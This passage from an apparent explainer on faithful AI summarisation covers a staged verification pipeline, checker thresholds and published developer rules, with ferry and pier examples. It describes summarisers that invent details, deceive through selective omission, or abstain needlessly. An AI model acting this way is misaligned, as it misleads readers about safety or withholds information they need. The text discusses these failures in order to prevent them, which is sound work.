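3. *Restate within limits.* The model may shorten, reword and combine the selected sentences, but it must keep every condition, hedge and attribution. Its draft begins, "The ferry isn't running, and the replacement bus runs every half hour but does not carry bicycles, so neither will take you and your bike." The new risk is distortion or elaboration. Here the model has invented a timetable.

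4. *Copy numbers and names exactly.* The model leaves slots for dates, amounts and names, and software fills them from the notice. This prevents a slip such as "13 March", but the software can put the right value in the wrong place. "The ferry will resume on 3 March" contains a genuine date, so a check that looks only for numbers missing from the source would accept it.

5. *Check each claim.* A verifier compares each claim with the whole notice, reading the claim together with the sentences around it. It should flag the timetable. The new risk is the verifier's own error. It could pass the timetable, or reject the correct conclusion about the bicycle because no single sentence states it.

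6. *Delete, quote or abstain.* The system deletes a doubtful claim if the passenger doesn't need it. If the source covers the point and the model has distorted it, the system quotes the source instead. If the passenger asked for something the source doesn't contain, the system says so. Deletion can remove something useful, and a quotation can miss the point, as one did in the repair experiment by Mulakkayala and colleagues. The system may also abstain from a question that the source does answer, if step 1 dropped the relevant sentence.

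The finished answer might be:

> The ferry isn't running and the replacement bus doesn't carry bicycles, so neither will take you and your bike. The notice doesn't give a bus timetable, but it includes this statement about the ferry's return: "The operator said it would resume service within two weeks if the harbour authority approved repairs to the north pier."

The answer combines a paraphrase, an inference, a statement that something is missing and a quotation. The whole answer needs one more reading, because deleting text can leave a "so" or a "he" after the wrong sentence.

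Adding steps doesn't always make a system safer. If each of six steps independently introduced an error into 2% of answers and no later step corrected it, about 11% of answers would end up with an error (1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.11). A dosage lookup that displays the original passage can skip the restating and slot-filling steps.

### How strict should the checker be?

The expected-cost rule also applies to single claims. Let p be the probability that the source supports a claim. Keeping the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_u, and deleting it has an expected cost of p·c_o if the reader needed it. The system should therefore keep the claim when:

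p > c_u / (c_u + c_o)

With the hospital's costs of 100 and 50, the cut-off is about 0.67. But this cut-off works only if the verifier's score is a true probability, and often it isn't. Mulakkayala and colleagues' verifier gave 2,050 claims less than a 10% chance of being supported. If the scores were accurate, over 90% of those claims would be unsupported, but human annotators had marked only 46% as unsupported.

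A safer approach is to set the cut-off using claims that people have labelled. The table shows the results at three cut-offs for the 6,921 claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to human labels.

| Flag claims that score below | Unsupported claims caught | Other claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 952 | 1,098 |
| 0.50 | 1,035 | 1,549 |
| 0.90 | 1,098 | 2,217 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.50 catches 83 more unsupported claims and flags 451 more sound ones, or 5.4 for each extra catch. Suppose the system deletes everything it flags, and every sound claim it deletes is a harmful omission. The higher cut-off is then worthwhile only if an unsupported claim is more than 5.4 times as harmful as an omission. For the hospital it is twice as harmful, so 0.10 is better. If only one in five of the deleted sound claims were a harmful omission, the break-even ratio would fall to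 about 1.1, and 0.50 would be better.

The best cut-off probably also depends on the task. The same cut-off of 0.50 sent 49.6% of claims for repair when the task was answering questions, compared with 34.3% when it was summarizing. Mulakkayala and colleagues suggest a separate or recalibrated cut-off for each task but did not test one.

The case for rewriting suspect text rather than deleting it grows stronger as the checker becomes less reliable. In answers that annotators considered clean, deletion left 74.6% of the text, while rewriting left 90.0%. However, rewriting can introduce new mistakes.

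### What developers ask of their models

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, covers tasks that transform a text, such as translating it or changing its format. In these tasks, the model should change only what the user or developer asked it to change.

OpenAI gives the example of code meant to find the smallest number in a list. The code starts its search from zero, so it wrongly returns zero for any list of positive numbers. If someone asks the model only to add type annotations, the model should leave the bug in place. In a chat, it should also point out the bug, but if the developer has asked for only code, it should say nothing about it.

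The same rule would apply to a translation model that detects a wrong date. If its instructions allow only the translation, it will pass on the mistake without flagging it, so a developer who wants warnings has to give the model a place to put them. The rule also suggests that a model asked to shorten a text shouldn't turn one successful trial into "is effective", because nobody asked it to strengthen the claim.

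These rules are from the version of 27 October 2025, which OpenAI has since updated. They describe a goal that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully meet.

OpenAI ranks a model's possible responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also tells models to leave out a detail if they are unsure of it and the answer doesn't need it. A model can't know in advance which of its answers are wrong, so how sure it should be before answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with no answer.

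*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the values it wants its Claude models to have, asks for both helpfulness and honesty. It says Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as an "automatically safe choice", because withholding useful information has downsides too. A summariser that abstains whenever its checker gives an uncertain result would avoid many errors but fail to give users information they need.

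### Misleading with accurate sentences

OpenAI's rules require more than literal accuracy. They define lying by omission as deliberately withholding information that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". They also forbid a model from steering people towards an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to write deceptive summaries.

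To see how an accurate summary can deceive, suppose an inspector's report on the Harwick pier contains two sentences:

> The railings, lights and steps are in excellent condition. The supports are close to collapse.

A summary that copies only the first sentence is true and fully supported by the report. But readers expect a summary of an inspection to mention any serious problems, so if it mentions only good news, they will reasonably conclude that the pier is safe.

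Both of OpenAI's prohibitions depend on intent, since one refers to deliberate withholding and the other to an agenda. A weak selector that dropped the second sentence by accident would break neither, though it would fall short of OpenAI's separate requirement for accurate and useful work. A visitor to the pier would be in the same danger whether the omission was deliberate or accidental. Developers can seldom establish a model's intent, so testing the effect is more practical. They can show people the summary, then the omitted sentences, and ask whether the omitted sentences would change what they believe or do.

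Another test for manipulation, from Anthropic, is whether Claude would be comfortable telling people how it is trying to influence them. A summariser could apply this test to its choice of sentences. It would be easy to admit leaving out the paint colours to save space, but harder to admit leaving out the supports because they might put visitors off.

OpenAI's rule against lying is a default that a developer's explicit instructions can override, although using the output to mislead others may break OpenAI's usage policies. Someone who asks the pier owner's chatbot for a summary of the inspector's report can't be sure the default still applies, so they would be wise to read the report itself.
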